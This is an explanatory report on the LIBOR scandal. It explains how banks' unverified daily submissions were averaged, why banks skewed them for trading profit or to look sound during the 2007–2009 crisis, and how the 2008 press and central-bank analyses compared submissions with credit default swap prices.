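# LIBOR manipulation as a failure of an unverified, self-reported benchmark

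## What was LIBOR, and what did banks report each morning?

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an average interest rate that represented what large banks would pay to borrow from one another for short periods without collateral. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a London trade association, published it every business day from 1986 until 2014, when a new administrator took over and continued it until 2023. Lenders and traders worldwide wrote LIBOR into contracts ranging from home mortgages to derivatives, which at its height had a total face value of at least $300 trillion.

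Each morning a small group of banks estimated the interest rates they would pay to borrow, and the British Bankers' Association's agent averaged these estimates to produce LIBOR. Banks did not have to show that their figures matched real loans. From at least 2005 some banks skewed their figures, either to profit on trades or to look healthier than they were in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Regulators' settlement with the British bank Barclays in June 2012 made this a public scandal.

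### Why lenders wanted one rate

On any given day one bank has more cash than it needs and another has less, and the second borrows from the first, sometimes overnight and sometimes for months. This is the interbank market. LIBOR concerned unsecured borrowing in that market: the borrower pledges nothing that the lender could seize and sell if the loan went bad, so the lender charges for the risk. Hou and Skeie (2014), in *LIBOR*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, split the rate into its parts:

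LIBOR = overnight risk-free rate over the life of the loan + term premium + bank credit risk + liquidity risk + term risk premium

The first two terms are what even a perfectly safe borrower would pay to borrow over that period. The rest compensates the lender for the risk that the bank defaults, for having cash tied up, and for the risk that any of the other terms differs from what was expected. A bank's borrowing cost therefore reveals something about the bank.

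The demand for a common rate came from long loans. A bank may fund a five-year loan by borrowing for three months at a time, so a fixed-rate loan can start to lose money if short-term rates rise. A floating-rate loan passes the change on to the customer because its interest resets every few months, but it needs an outside rate to reset to. American banks used to quote such loans at a margin over a "prime rate" that each bank chose for itself, so careful borrowers had to shop around (Duffie and Stein, 2015, *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*). With one published rate, a customer could see at once whether a quoted margin was competitive. A government rate, such as the yield on US Treasury bills, would have suited lenders less well because it leaves out the credit risk of banks. When lenders grow nervous about banks in general, banks' funding costs rise, while Treasury yields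 may fall.

LIBOR is usually dated to 1969, when a syndicate led by the American bank Manufacturers Hanover lent $80 million to the Shah of Iran. The Greek banker Minos Zombanakis, who arranged the loan, tied its interest to the funding costs that a set of reference banks reported. Use of the rate grew rapidly in the early 1980s, along with new financial instruments that needed a standard rate for settlement. By the middle of that decade, the reporting banks had also begun to borrow heavily on LIBOR-based terms, which gave them a reason to report low rates. According to Hou and Skeie, this conflict of interest led the BBA to take over the rate in 1986 and formalise how it collected the data.

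Contracts usually set interest at "LIBOR plus x", with x measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a company owed six-month LIBOR plus 200 basis points, and six-month LIBOR stood at 3.10% on the reset date, the company paid 5.10% for the next half-year. The BBA began by publishing LIBOR for three currencies. By 2012 it published 150 rates a day, covering ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths from overnight to a year. The three-month dollar rate mattered most.

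### A question about a loan that might not exist

The BBA chose a panel of banks for each currency, based on their reputation, activity in the London market and expertise in the currency. The dollar, sterling and yen panels each had sixteen banks for most of the period that investigators later examined. For each loan length, every panel bank had to state the rate at which it could borrow funds "by asking for and then accepting inter-bank offers" in "a reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. This answer was called the bank's submission, and the employee who sent it was called the submitter.

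The wording, which dates from 1998, asked for the rate at which a bank "could" borrow, and the Association of Corporate Treasurers, a professional body for company finance staff, describes LIBOR from then on as a hypothetical transaction rate. A panel bank that did not need to borrow yen for seven months still submitted a seven-month yen rate. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the discussion paper of a review that the British government commissioned after the Barclays settlement, called it unlikely that every panel bank would need unsecured funds in every currency and maturity each day. Banks therefore based their submissions largely on what they thought borrowing would cost them. This let the BBA publish 150 rates daily even though there was little actual lending at many of those maturities.

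Other parts of the question were loose too. The BBA did not define a reasonable market size, though Hou and Skeie mention a suggestion that the industry customarily took it to be a few hundred million dollars. Different lenders might quote different rates within the same few minutes, and a $50 million loan might carry a different rate from a $500 million loan. A submitter could therefore reasonably pick from a range of rates on any given day, and the width of that range varied with market conditions, as the UK Supreme Court judge Leggatt (2025) explained in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo*, a ruling on two traders' convictions. When the market offered no loans for a given period, BBA guidance of July 2009 told the bank to use its market knowledge and submit a rate that fairly reflected its own opinion.

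There is a good record of how one bank went about this. In the settlement papers of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, the main dollar submitter at Barclays appears as a man with more than 25 years in the dollar money markets, who had been setting the bank's figures since 1995. His desk's main job was to make sure that Barclays had enough cash each day, so he was well placed to know what borrowing cost. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012) lists what he and his assistant consulted:

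- cash loans that had taken place in the London dollar market, and whether Barclays could get a reasonable amount at those rates
- talk from brokers, overnight financial news and the bank's own research
- central banks' interest-rate decisions, and what the market expected the US Federal Reserve to do next
- earlier LIBOR submissions, those of Barclays and those of the other panel banks

The submitters then chose a number for each loan length and typed it into a spreadsheet. Barclays had no written procedure for choosing the numbers and did not ask the submitters to document their reasons. BBA rules required each bank to submit without reference to the others' rates, but every submitter could see the others' submissions from the day before.

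### From sixteen figures to one

Banks entered their figures between 11:00 and 11:10 London time, to at least two decimal places. The data company Thomson Reuters, acting as the BBA's agent, sorted the figures for each currency and loan length, threw out the highest and lowest quarters, and averaged the rest. This average, called a trimmed mean, was the day's fixing.

Here is the procedure with invented figures for three-month dollars and a panel of sixteen.

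| | Submissions, sorted (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest four, discarded | 3.05, 3.07, 3.08, 3.09 |
| Middle eight, averaged | 3.10, 3.10, 3.11, 3.12, 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.14 |
| Highest four, discarded | 3.15, 3.17, 3.20, 3.30 |

The middle eight add up to 24.96, and an eighth of that is 3.12, so the fixing is 3.12%.

Trimming protects the fixing well against an extreme figure. If the bank at 3.30 had typed 33.0 by mistake, the fixing would not have moved. But if a bank in the middle group had raised its figure from 3.13 to 3.14, the fixing would have risen by an eighth of a basis point.

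A bank can move the fixing even when its own figure is discarded. Suppose one of the two banks at 3.12 submits 3.00 instead. Its figure falls into the bottom four and drops out of the average, and the 3.09 that was there moves up into the middle group. The middle eight now add up to 24.93 and the fixing falls to 3.11625%, more than a third of a basis point lower. Submitting 2.00 would have had the same effect. The trimmed mean limits one bank's influence but does not eliminate it, and Leggatt remarks that traders would have realised this. Two or more banks pushing the same way can move the fixing further.

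Real submissions could be even closer together than those in the invented example. On one day in November 2005, seven of the middle eight submissions for one-month dollars were 4.29% and the eighth, from Deutsche Bank, was 4.295%. The fixing was 4.29063%.

By 2012 the smallest panel had six banks and the largest had eighteen. For an eighteen-bank panel, the agent still discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the remaining ten.

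### Published under the bank's own name

The fixings came out by noon, along with each bank's submissions. Anyone with a data subscription could look up the rate Barclays or Citigroup claimed it would pay that morning to borrow dollars for three months, and compare it with its rivals' rates.

The BBA intended the immediate publication of each bank's submission as a safeguard. Kiff, in *LIBOR*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes it as a rule to make banks report truthfully. In quiet times this logic is sound, because a bank that reports an odd figure does so in front of people who lend to it every week. But the rule also made each submission a public statement about the bank's own credit. A high figure could mean that other banks had become wary of lending to it.

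Outsiders could compare a bank's LIBOR submission with the price of credit default swaps (CDS) on its debt. A CDS is insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The premium is higher when the market thinks the borrower is riskier. When the price of insuring a bank's debt rises, its cost of unsecured borrowing should rise too, at least over similar periods, and so should its LIBOR submission.

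Two banking and market associations set up a separate benchmark for the euro, EURIBOR, in 1999. Each EURIBOR panel bank estimated the rate at which one "prime bank" was offering euro deposits to another within the euro area at 11 a.m. Brussels time, which the code of conduct described as "the best price between the best banks". The estimate described the market for an unnamed first-class borrower and made no direct claim about the submitter's own bank, so a high figure was less embarrassing than in LIBOR. It was also harder to check, because the code never defined a prime bank and the submitter had to consider what any such bank might offer any other. Leggatt thought EURIBOR was arguably the more subjective of the two benchmarks. Its panel was larger, with as many as 48 banks at one time, and only the top and bottom 15% of submissions were discarded in the calculation.

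### What the BBA checked

The BBA, a trade body for banks that no regulator supervised, wrote LIBOR's definition, picked the panels and licensed the data. Before publishing, Thomson Reuters compared each submission with limits set by a BBA committee. According to HM Treasury, those limits served mainly to catch unintended errors and large jumps, because it is hard to specify beforehand what a manipulative change looks like. If a figure breached a limit, Thomson Reuters contacted the bank, and an unresolved query went to the BBA's LIBOR manager and possibly on to a subcommittee. These checks would have caught a misplaced decimal point, but most likely not a figure five basis points below what the submitter believed on a day when the market had moved by ten.

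No one routinely compared banks' submissions with records of actual loans or trades. The BBA's instructions did not specify which data banks should use or require them to consider loans they had made. In an example from Hou and Skeie, a bank could claim that it could borrow $100 million for three months at 3.5% and never have to provide evidence.

The BBA's Foreign Exchange and Money Markets Committee oversaw LIBOR. Its chairman and both deputy chairmen came from panel banks, and one member was a Barclays employee. The BBA named the firms on the committee but not the people. If the committee's disciplinary arm concluded that a bank was breaking the rules, it could send written guidance, demand a new audit of the bank's process, or recommend dropping the bank from the panel at the next review, held every two years. Submitting to LIBOR and running it were not regulated activities under British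 law, so the Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, had no specific rules for either.

### What depended on the number

Most of the money that depended on LIBOR was in derivatives, especially interest-rate swaps. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a floating rate such as LIBOR, both calculated on an agreed sum called the notional amount, which never changes hands. Suppose a swap has a notional amount of $1 billion, a fixed rate of 3%, and payments every three months. If LIBOR is set at 3.12%, the side paying the floating rate owes the difference, 0.12% a year on $1 billion, or about $300,000 for the quarter. Each additional basis point (0.01%) costs that side another $25,000 a quarter.

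HM Treasury estimated the notional value of contracts that used LIBOR as follows.

| Type of contract | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Syndicated loans (several banks lending together) | about $10 trillion |
| Floating-rate notes (bonds with a variable rate) | about $3 trillion |
| Interest-rate swaps | $165–230 trillion |
| Exchange-traded interest-rate futures and options | $30 trillion |
| Forward rate agreements (bets on a single future fixing) | $25–30 trillion |

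The review put the total at "at least $300tn". The lines add up to between $233 trillion and $303 trillion, so that figure takes the top of each range, though the list is not exhaustive. Nobody kept a full register of such contracts, and the review had to assume that half of all contracts in these categories referred to LIBOR. For the dollar alone, Duffie and Stein report that LIBOR was used in 65% of swaps, 97% of syndicated loans and about 15% of home mortgages that banks had not packaged into securities. The BBA's figures were $350 trillion of swaps and $10 trillion of loans, and some published estimates went as high as $800 trillion.

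One of the largest LIBOR figures is $564 trillion, the CFTC's total for the 2011 volume of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Eurodollar contract, a future on three-month dollar LIBOR. It counts every trade during the year, including those that cancelled earlier trades, so it cannot be added to the value of contracts outstanding on one day.

These totals are notional amounts, used only to calculate interest, and are not money that anyone stood to lose. An error of one basis point on $300 trillion, sustained for a year, would shift $30 billion between the two sides of the contracts. Large dealers held swaps in both directions, so much of this would have cancelled out within each firm. The rest would have been a gain for one party and an equal loss for another, and the banks that supplied the figures were among the parties.

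## Why would a bank submit a figure it did not believe?

Banks had two reasons, both of which Duffie and Stein also give. A bank that held contracts tied to LIBOR could make money by nudging the fixing, and a bank that reported a high borrowing cost under its own name risked looking weak. In this report, a trader-influenced submission is one that a bank moved to suit its own trades, and lowballing means submitting a low figure to look sound.

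The two kinds of false figure differed in size and direction. To benefit its trading positions, a bank needed a higher figure on some days and a lower one on others, often by a single basis point. A bank afraid of looking weak had reason to submit a lower figure, sometimes by 20 basis points, and the pressure to do so lasted for months. In *The LIBOR Scandal* (2012), the Levy Economics Institute placed traders' requests before the crisis and lowballing during it, and complained that politicians and the press had treated them as the same thing. The motives were different, but the periods overlapped, as Barclays traders were still asking for favourable submissions in 2009.

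### Small moves for a trading profit

Each floating payment on a swap depends only on the LIBOR fixing on its reset date. Suppose a bank will receive three months of LIBOR interest on $10 billion, and the rate resets on Monday. The bank gains from a high fixing that day. On Tuesday different contracts reset, and the bank may be paying LIBOR on those. Its traders could therefore want the same rate up one day and down the next, or a high one-month rate and a low three-month rate on the same morning.

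Dollar money markets count a year as 360 days, so one basis point on $10 billion for 90 days is worth:

$10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 90/360 = $250,000

Some banks had far more than this at stake. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) cites Deutsche Bank's calculation that on 30 September 2008 it stood to make or lose €68 million for each basis point that LIBOR or EURIBOR moved. At that rate, a quarter of a basis point was worth €17 million.

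### How far one bank could move the fixing

If a bank on a sixteen-bank panel changes its figure and stays among the middle eight, the fixing moves by one-eighth of the change. An increase of 4 basis points would therefore raise the fixing by half a basis point and earn the bank $125,000 on the $10 billion position.

There is a ceiling on this. Hold the other fifteen submissions fixed and sort them from lowest to highest as x1 to x15. If the bank submits something very low, its figure drops out along with x1, x2 and x3, and the average covers x4 to x11. If it submits something very high, the average covers x5 to x12. The two averages share seven figures and differ only in that one contains x4 and the other x12. The most that one bank can shift the fixing, from one extreme to the other, is therefore

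(x12 − x4) / 8

For either of the two banks that submitted 3.12 in the previous section's invented panel, x4 is 3.09 and x12 is 3.15, so the full swing is 6/8, or three quarters, of a basis point. Starting from its honest figure, the bank can move the rate by half of that in either direction. Going below 3.09 or above 3.15 adds no further profit and makes the lie easier to spot. A manipulating bank should therefore tend to stop near the edge of the middle group, a pattern that economists later looked for in the data.

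The formula also means that one bank's power to move the fixing depends on how much the other banks' submissions differ. *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, a doctoral dissertation (Youle, 2014), compares two days for three-month dollar LIBOR. On 2 January 2007, fifteen of the sixteen banks submitted the same figure, so no bank could have moved the fixing by acting alone. On 21 October 2008, the banks submitted eleven different figures, and the middle group spanned 15 basis points. One bank could then move the fixing by nearly 2 basis points, worth almost $470,000 on the $10 billion position. The crisis made it easier for traders to manipulate the fixing at the same time that it gave managers a reason to understate their banks' borrowing costs.

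Eisl and his co-authors measured this room for manipulation for every day from January 2005 to June 2012. They replaced the lowest actual submission with the highest and recalculated the fixing, then did the same with the lowest two and the lowest three. This measures how far banks could have moved the rate, whether or not any of them did. These are the average effects on three-month rates, in basis points.

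| Benchmark | Banks on panel, June 2012 | One bank | Three banks | Three banks, to June 2007 | Three banks, from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 | 1.25 | 4.58 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.16 | 2.15 |
| EURIBOR | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Larger panels dilute each bank's influence, but on contracts this large even the small amount by which one bank can move EURIBOR is valuable. A sixth of a basis point on €10 billion for three months comes to a little over €40,000.

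### Why a high figure was dangerous

Large banks fund much of what they own with short-term loans that they have to keep renewing. If lenders begin to doubt a bank and stop renewing, it can run out of cash even when its assets are worth more than its debts. Each lender also has a reason to stop lending before the others do. Even a false report that a bank is paying more than its rivals to borrow can therefore help push up its borrowing costs. Bonaldi (2024), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, notes that an above-average submission could raise a bank's funding costs or even set off a run.

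A bank's submission could affect its reputation because the BBA published it under the bank's name, along with the average. According to UC3Nomics' *The LIBOR Mechanism and its Strikingly Rounded Submissions*, banks with spare cash to lend and stock-market traders worried about banks' stability both read these submissions closely. A high figure attracted more lenders but also led them to ask for a higher rate, while a low figure made a better impression on the traders.

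*Cheap Talk and Strategic Rounding in LIBOR Submissions* (2020), by Hernando-Veciana and colleagues, treats the submissions as "cheap talk", meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. It shows that in normal conditions truthful reporting can be an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no bank gains by abandoning on its own. This may be why the system held up in calm markets. In times of stress, only "coarse" equilibria survive, in which submissions give only a rough idea of a bank's borrowing costs. The data fit this prediction in one respect, since banks rounded their figures more often when they became riskier.

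Once most of the panel was lowballing, a bank that alone told the truth looked weaker than it was. Suppose all sixteen banks would pay 5.00% to borrow, but fifteen submit 4.80% and the sixteenth submits 5.00%. A reader who trusts the figures concludes that the sixteenth bank pays 20 basis points more than its rivals. A reader who knows that banks are understating their rates by about 20 basis points adds 20 to every figure and concludes that the honest bank pays 5.20%. The fixing stays at 4.80% because the honest bank's figure is among the four highest, which are excluded from the calculation.

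On 3 September 2007, Barclays's submissions for three dollar maturities were 6 to 9 basis points above the next highest bank's. The same day, a Bloomberg column headed "Barclays Takes a Money Market Beating" raised the question of what lenders knew about the bank. Its use of an emergency lending facility at the Bank of England was another ground for suspicion. Senior managers then told the submitters to stay closer to the other banks' figures, although managers believed those were already too low. On one day that November, Barclays submitted 5.30% for a maturity at which its submitters believed 5.50% was right.

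Outsiders had no good way to tell whether Barclays was more honest than its rivals or in worse shape. The Levy Economics Institute raises the possibility that it was in worse shape in the autumn of 2008, when it had turned down direct government support and may really have had to pay more to borrow than banks that accepted the support.

*Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (King and Lewis, 2020), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, includes this pressure in a model of how banks choose their submissions. In the model, a bank faces one penalty for submitting a figure that differs from its true borrowing cost and another for differing from the panel's average, in either direction. The second penalty makes the riskiest banks understate the most, because their true costs are furthest above the average. Both penalties shrink when the panel's figures are widely spread, on the reasoning that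 a lie is harder to detect when the banks already disagree.

Publishing names therefore gave banks a reason to lowball but made trader-influenced submissions riskier. Youle points out that hiding the names would have removed the stigma while making it easier to cheat for profit. He adds that a bank that lowballs can at least say it was preventing a panic, whereas a bank that moves the rate for its own positions must be taking the money from someone. This is only a partial excuse, because a fixing that is too low also costs everyone who is owed interest at LIBOR.

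### When many banks shade the same way

Trimming removes figures that are far from the rest, so it does not correct an error that all the banks share. If all sixteen banks take 20 basis points off their honest figures, the eight figures left after trimming are all 20 points too low, and the fixing falls by exactly 20 points. This can happen without any agreement between the banks, simply because each is afraid to submit the highest figure.

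Smaller groups can also overcome the trimming. In the invented panel, where the honest fixing was 3.12%, suppose banks switch to a false low figure one at a time, starting with the highest submitter and working down.

| Banks submitting a false figure | Fixing if they submit 3.00% | Fixing if they submit 2.00% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11375% | 3.11375% |
| 2 | 3.10625% | 3.10625% |
| 3 | 3.09875% | 3.09875% |
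| 4 | 3.09% | 3.09% |
| 5 | 3.075% | 2.95% |

If up to four banks submit false figures, all of those figures drop out of the average, so it makes no difference how false they are. If a fifth bank joins them, one false figure enters the average. Youle observes that five banks acting together could therefore move the rate as far as they liked, limited only by the risk of being caught.

The conference paper *Libor rate manipulation & optimal design* gives little reason to expect that a stricter trim would have solved this. With more figures discarded, each remaining one would count for more, so the average could become more or less accurate.

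Cooperation also raises each participant's profit. Suppose the four highest banks in the table each have a $10 billion position that gains from a low fixing. If the highest bank acts alone, it lowers the fixing by 0.625 of a basis point and makes about $156,000. If all four act together, the fixing falls by 3 basis points and each makes $750,000.

A trader might not have needed to approach other banks directly. The Barclays record shows that submitters listened to what brokers said about where the market was. A broker who gave several submitters the same slanted account could have moved several submissions at once, perhaps without the submitters knowing they were helping anyone.

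Economists disagree about how much collusion to expect. Bonaldi doubts that whole banks colluded over dollar LIBOR, because banks with opposite positions would want the rate to move in opposite directions, and because managers would have had to coordinate both their submissions and their trading books while regulators were watching. Economists in Amsterdam and Berlin do not think such obstacles were decisive. *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017), a University of Amsterdam announcement, reports their work showing that subsets of the large banks could have taken part in a cartel. Individual traders could collude much more easily than managers, since they needed only matching positions on the same reset date. In its 2012 settlement with UBS, the CFTC found that the bank had colluded with at least four other panel banks over yen LIBOR.

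### A model with both motives

Bonaldi's model puts the trading motive and the reputation motive into one equation. Each morning every bank learns its true borrowing cost, which is the sum of a market-wide cost that all the banks know and a private part that only it knows. The banks then choose their submissions at the same moment, without consulting each other. Each one tries to maximise the expected value of

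a × fixing + v × (fixing − submission) − g × (true cost − submission)²

The first term is the profit or loss on the bank's contracts. The number a is positive if the bank gains from a high fixing and negative if it gains from a low one. The second term is the benefit of looking safer than the average bank, and v is always positive. The third is the expected penalty for lying, through lost credibility or fines. It is small for small lies, but doubling the size of the lie quadruples it.

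To find the best submission, consider what happens when a bank raises its figure very slightly. The fixing responds only if the figure is in the middle eight, and then by an eighth of the change. If p is the probability of being in the middle eight, the expected fixing rises by p/8 of the change. The bank weighs this against the reputation it gives up and the change in the cost of lying. The effects balance when

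submission = true cost − v + p × (a + v)/8

where a and v are now expressed in basis points, relative to the cost of lying (both have been divided by 2g).

The trading motive, a, is divided by eight and multiplied by a probability, p, before it affects the submission, while almost all of the reputational motive, v, is subtracted directly. If p is one half, a bank with a = 8 and no concern for its reputation submits half a basis point above its true cost, while a bank with v = 8 and no trading position submits 7.5 basis points below. The same gain per basis point produces a lie fifteen times as large because a bank has complete control over its own figure and very little over the fixing. This accounts for much of the difference in size between trader-influenced submissions and lowballing.

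There is a second difference, which concerns what happens when the agent averages the lies. Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman (2017), in *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, model a benchmark based on real loans, with the trading motive alone. Banks can distort the rates on their loans but pay to do so, and the administrator can fine them. Each bank's exposure is private, may point either way, and is unrelated to the others'. In the solution, manipulation shifts the benchmark by

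average exposure ÷ [number of banks × loans per bank × (cost of distorting a loan + fine)]

Banks that want a high rate offset banks that want a low one, leaving mostly noise, which shrinks as the panel or the fines grow. Lowballing has no such offset, because no bank wants to look weak by submitting a high rate. The cancellation also depends on banks' exposures being unrelated. Youle estimated these exposures from three-month dollar submissions and found that most banks gained from a low rate, and that by late 2009 this incentive alone was lowering the fixing by about 8 basis points.

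Bonaldi fitted his own model to three-month dollar submissions from September 2007 to December 2010, using no other data on borrowing costs. He could separate the motives because they distort a bank's submissions differently. Concern for reputation lowers all of them by nearly the same amount, while trading exposure mainly shifts those likely to be counted in the average, which skews their distribution. Submissions alone could not reveal lowballing if every bank did it equally, so he calculated only a minimum for what LIBOR would have been had banks submitted honestly. That minimum was above the published rate throughout the period, by an average of 25 basis points in the aftermath of the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy of September 2008. Concern for reputation was the main cause of the gap.

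The estimate assumes that no panel bank was persistently riskier than the others, which is hard to accept for 2008. When Bonaldi replaced this assumption with an outside measure of the market-wide cost, reputation still came out as the main motive, but he could no longer calculate the minimum. The model also treats each bank as a single decision-maker with a steady overall position. It is poorly suited to a bank whose traders want the rate up one day and down the next, because their requests largely cancel out over time. Bonaldi reports no evidence of manipulation before September 2007, but Barclays traders had been making such requests since at least 2005.

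## What did the 2008 press analysis compare, and what did it show?

In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal compared the rates that the sixteen banks on the dollar LIBOR panel said they would pay to borrow with the price of insuring their debt against default. The two measures had moved apart since late January. Insurance prices implied that three-month dollar LIBOR was about a quarter of a percentage point too low and that Citigroup's submissions were 0.87 points too low. The comparison made the submissions look wrong, but without records of interbank loans the newspaper could not show that anyone had lied.

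### Doubts already in print

Bankers had questioned LIBOR in the Financial Times in 2007, soon after credit markets seized up. The trade magazine Risk covered the subject in January 2008. According to its later *In-depth introduction* to LIBOR, an unnamed bank treasurer complained that the rate "no longer reflects where even the biggest banks can borrow funds". He cited the two-month dollar fixing of 4.93% on 18 December 2007.

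In March 2008 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and use for research, published two papers that compared LIBOR with outside data. One of them, *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil* (Gyntelberg and Wooldridge, 2008), compared it with other published three-month rates in the same currency. The table gives the average gap between LIBOR and some of these rates, in basis points. A positive figure means LIBOR was lower.

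| Rate compared with LIBOR | 1 January – 8 August 2007 | 9 August 2007 – 30 January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar rate published by the Federal Reserve | −1.0 | 6.7 |
| Dollar rate set in Singapore | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| EURIBOR | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Yen rate set in Tokyo | −2.1 | −10.0 |
| Canadian dollar rate set in Canada | 7.4 | −8.4 |

The dollar was the only currency in which LIBOR rose substantially less than similar rates. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge accepted that this was consistent with banks submitting low figures to look sound, but they saw little evidence that most banks had done so. Many of the same banks were on the euro panel, and euro LIBOR had stayed level with EURIBOR. The finance professor Varma found this unconvincing in an April 2008 blog post, *Doubts on LIBOR*, arguing that European banks had probably borrowed about half a trillion dollars from American banks in short-term loans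 that they had to keep renewing, so they had more reason to submit low figures in dollars than in euros.

Two of the paper's other checks were weaker. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge drew 5,000 random samples a day from the panel's submissions and found that the resulting average did not differ significantly from the fixing. This tests whether the trimming distorts the average, but it cannot reveal an error that the banks share, because every sample contains it. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge also argued that banks' positions in Eurodollar futures would have rewarded a low LIBOR in the summer of 2007, and that the rate rose instead. But a sharp rise could still have been too small. The argument also seems to get the direction wrong, since a trader who has sold Eurodollar futures gains when LIBOR rises.

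The other paper, Michaud and Upper's *What drives interbank rates* (2008), ran a test close to the one the Journal later published. It compared panel banks' submissions with the prices of credit default swaps (CDS) on their debt. On any given day, banks whose debt cost more to insure did not submit significantly higher rates in dollars, euros or sterling. The middle half of the submissions rarely spanned more than 2 basis points, even at the height of the turmoil, although people in the market told Michaud and Upper that the rates banks actually paid varied more than usual. In January 2008, CDS prices rose sharply while the risk premium in LIBOR fell.

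Michaud and Upper attributed most of this to liquidity, meaning how badly each bank needed cash and how easily it could get it. They noted that banks might misrepresent their rates, since no bank had to trade at the rate it submitted. But because records of real loans were so hard to get, they used the submissions as a stand-in for actual borrowing costs. They would therefore have treated a false submission as evidence of real market conditions.

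### Peng's note and the first Journal article

On 10 April 2008, Scott Peng and two colleagues at Citigroup published a research note, "Is LIBOR Broken?", estimating that three-month dollar LIBOR was 20 to 30 basis points too low. *Memorandum and Order* (Buchwald, 2013), a US judge's ruling on investors' lawsuits against the panel banks, describes the two comparisons behind that estimate.

One comparison was between LIBOR and the Federal Reserve's figure for three-month dollar deposits outside the United States. Peng understood the Federal Reserve's figure to be a bid rate, the rate a borrower offers to pay. It should have been below LIBOR, which is based on what lenders ask, but it was 29 basis points above. The other comparison was between one-month LIBOR and the rate on one-month loans that the Federal Reserve was auctioning to banks against collateral. The collateral should have made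 these loans cheaper than LIBOR, yet banks were paying more for them. Peng's explanation was that banks were understating their borrowing rates when they reported them for LIBOR.

The deposit comparison was less solid than it appeared because the Federal Reserve's figure came from a broker's indicative quotes, collected at about 9:30 a.m. in New York. These quotes were supposed to reflect the upper end of the rates that first-class banks were paying. According to *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility* (Cheun and Raskin, 2008), an internal paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, only some analysts later realised this. Part of the 29 basis points may therefore have come from how the broker chose its quotes.

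Varma pointed out that the BIS had found a gap of only 7 basis points with the same series. He added that LIBOR had been 50 to 90 basis points above the rate on overnight index swaps, contracts whose price reflects where traders expect overnight rates to go. By that standard LIBOR was too high, but a three-month unsecured loan to a bank carries a risk of default that these swaps largely avoid. LIBOR should therefore be well above the swap rate in a banking crisis, and the comparison cannot show whether it was far enough above.

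The Journal's first article, by Carrick Mollenkamp, appeared on 16 April. It charted LIBOR against the Federal Reserve's deposit rate, cited Peng's estimate, and reported that bankers suspected their rivals of hiding what they paid. Mollenkamp also mentioned that banks might submit false rates to profit from derivatives, so CNNMoney's *Libor tinkering was no secret on Wall Street* (2012) is a little unfair in arguing that the analysts and journalists of 2008 all missed this motive. But the published evidence concerned lowballing. Comparisons that could be wrong by 10 or 20 basis points could not detect a trader-influenced submission that was one basis point off.

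### Seventeen basis points in two days

On the day of Mollenkamp's article, the BBA announced it would bring forward a review of LIBOR and threatened to expel any bank that had submitted inaccurate figures. The next day three-month dollar LIBOR rose from 2.7335% to 2.8175%, its largest one-day increase since 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds. It rose again on 18 April, for a two-day increase of 17 basis points.

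*Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too* (Mollenkamp, 2008) listed some of the first day's changes. HBOS raised its three-month dollar figure by 10 basis points to 2.86%, the highest on the panel, and HSBC raised its own by 12 basis points to 2.85%. Bank of America's was the lowest at 2.77%, up 2 basis points. HBOS said its increase reflected similar moves in American futures markets. Meanwhile, three-month sterling LIBOR fell by almost 2 basis points and euro LIBOR rose by half a basis point, so a general loss of confidence in banks is not a good explanation for the dollar increases.

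No single bank could have moved the fixing this far, so much of the panel must have raised its submissions at once, within a day of a public threat of expulsion. This suggests that the earlier submissions were too low, although public evidence alone could not rule out a coincidental rise in actual dollar borrowing costs that week.

Internal records later showed how one bank had chosen its submissions. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), part of the American settlement with the Swiss bank UBS, managers there had told submitters since August 2007 to "err on the low side" of the other banks. After the article, they told them to aim for the middle, and UBS raised its three-month dollar submission by 9.5 basis points on 17 April and by another 8.5 the next day. Both instructions were about how UBS would look compared with other banks, rather than what it would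 pay to borrow.

The correction was also incomplete. William Porter, a strategist at Credit Suisse, believed the three-month rate was still 40 basis points too low after the first day's jump. The Journal calculated a shortfall of about 25 basis points before the April article and 15 after it. At the beginning of June, UBS moved its submissions closer to the rates it was paying on other short-term debt. The rest of the panel did not follow, so UBS stood out as a high submitter, and within about two weeks a senior manager ordered its submissions back down.

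### Turning insurance prices into borrowing rates

On 29 May Mollenkamp and Mark Whitehouse published the Journal's analysis under the headline "Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate". They wanted an estimate of each bank's borrowing cost that did not come from the bank. Their method treated that cost as the sum of two parts, as the financial blogger Felix Salmon, in *Defending Libor*, described it in an attack on the article:

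implied borrowing rate = risk-free rate + default premium taken from CDS prices

Suppose, using invented figures, that a perfectly safe three-month loan pays 2.20% a year and insurance against a certain bank's default costs 0.80% a year. Someone who lends to the bank at 3.00% and buys the insurance keeps 2.20%, the same as on the safe loan, so the bank's implied borrowing rate is 3.00%. If the bank submits 2.70%, it is claiming that others would lend to it for only 1.90% after insurance, when they could earn 2.20% on the safe loan. The submission is 30 basis points below the implied rate.

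Mollenkamp and Whitehouse calculated this gap for every bank on the dollar panel, using data from 23 January to 16 April 2008. Three academics reviewed the work before publication: Darrell Duffie of Stanford, Mikhail Chernov of London Business School and David Juran of Columbia. Each thought the approach was reasonable, and one thought it showed "very convincingly" that reported rates were below what the market thought they should be.

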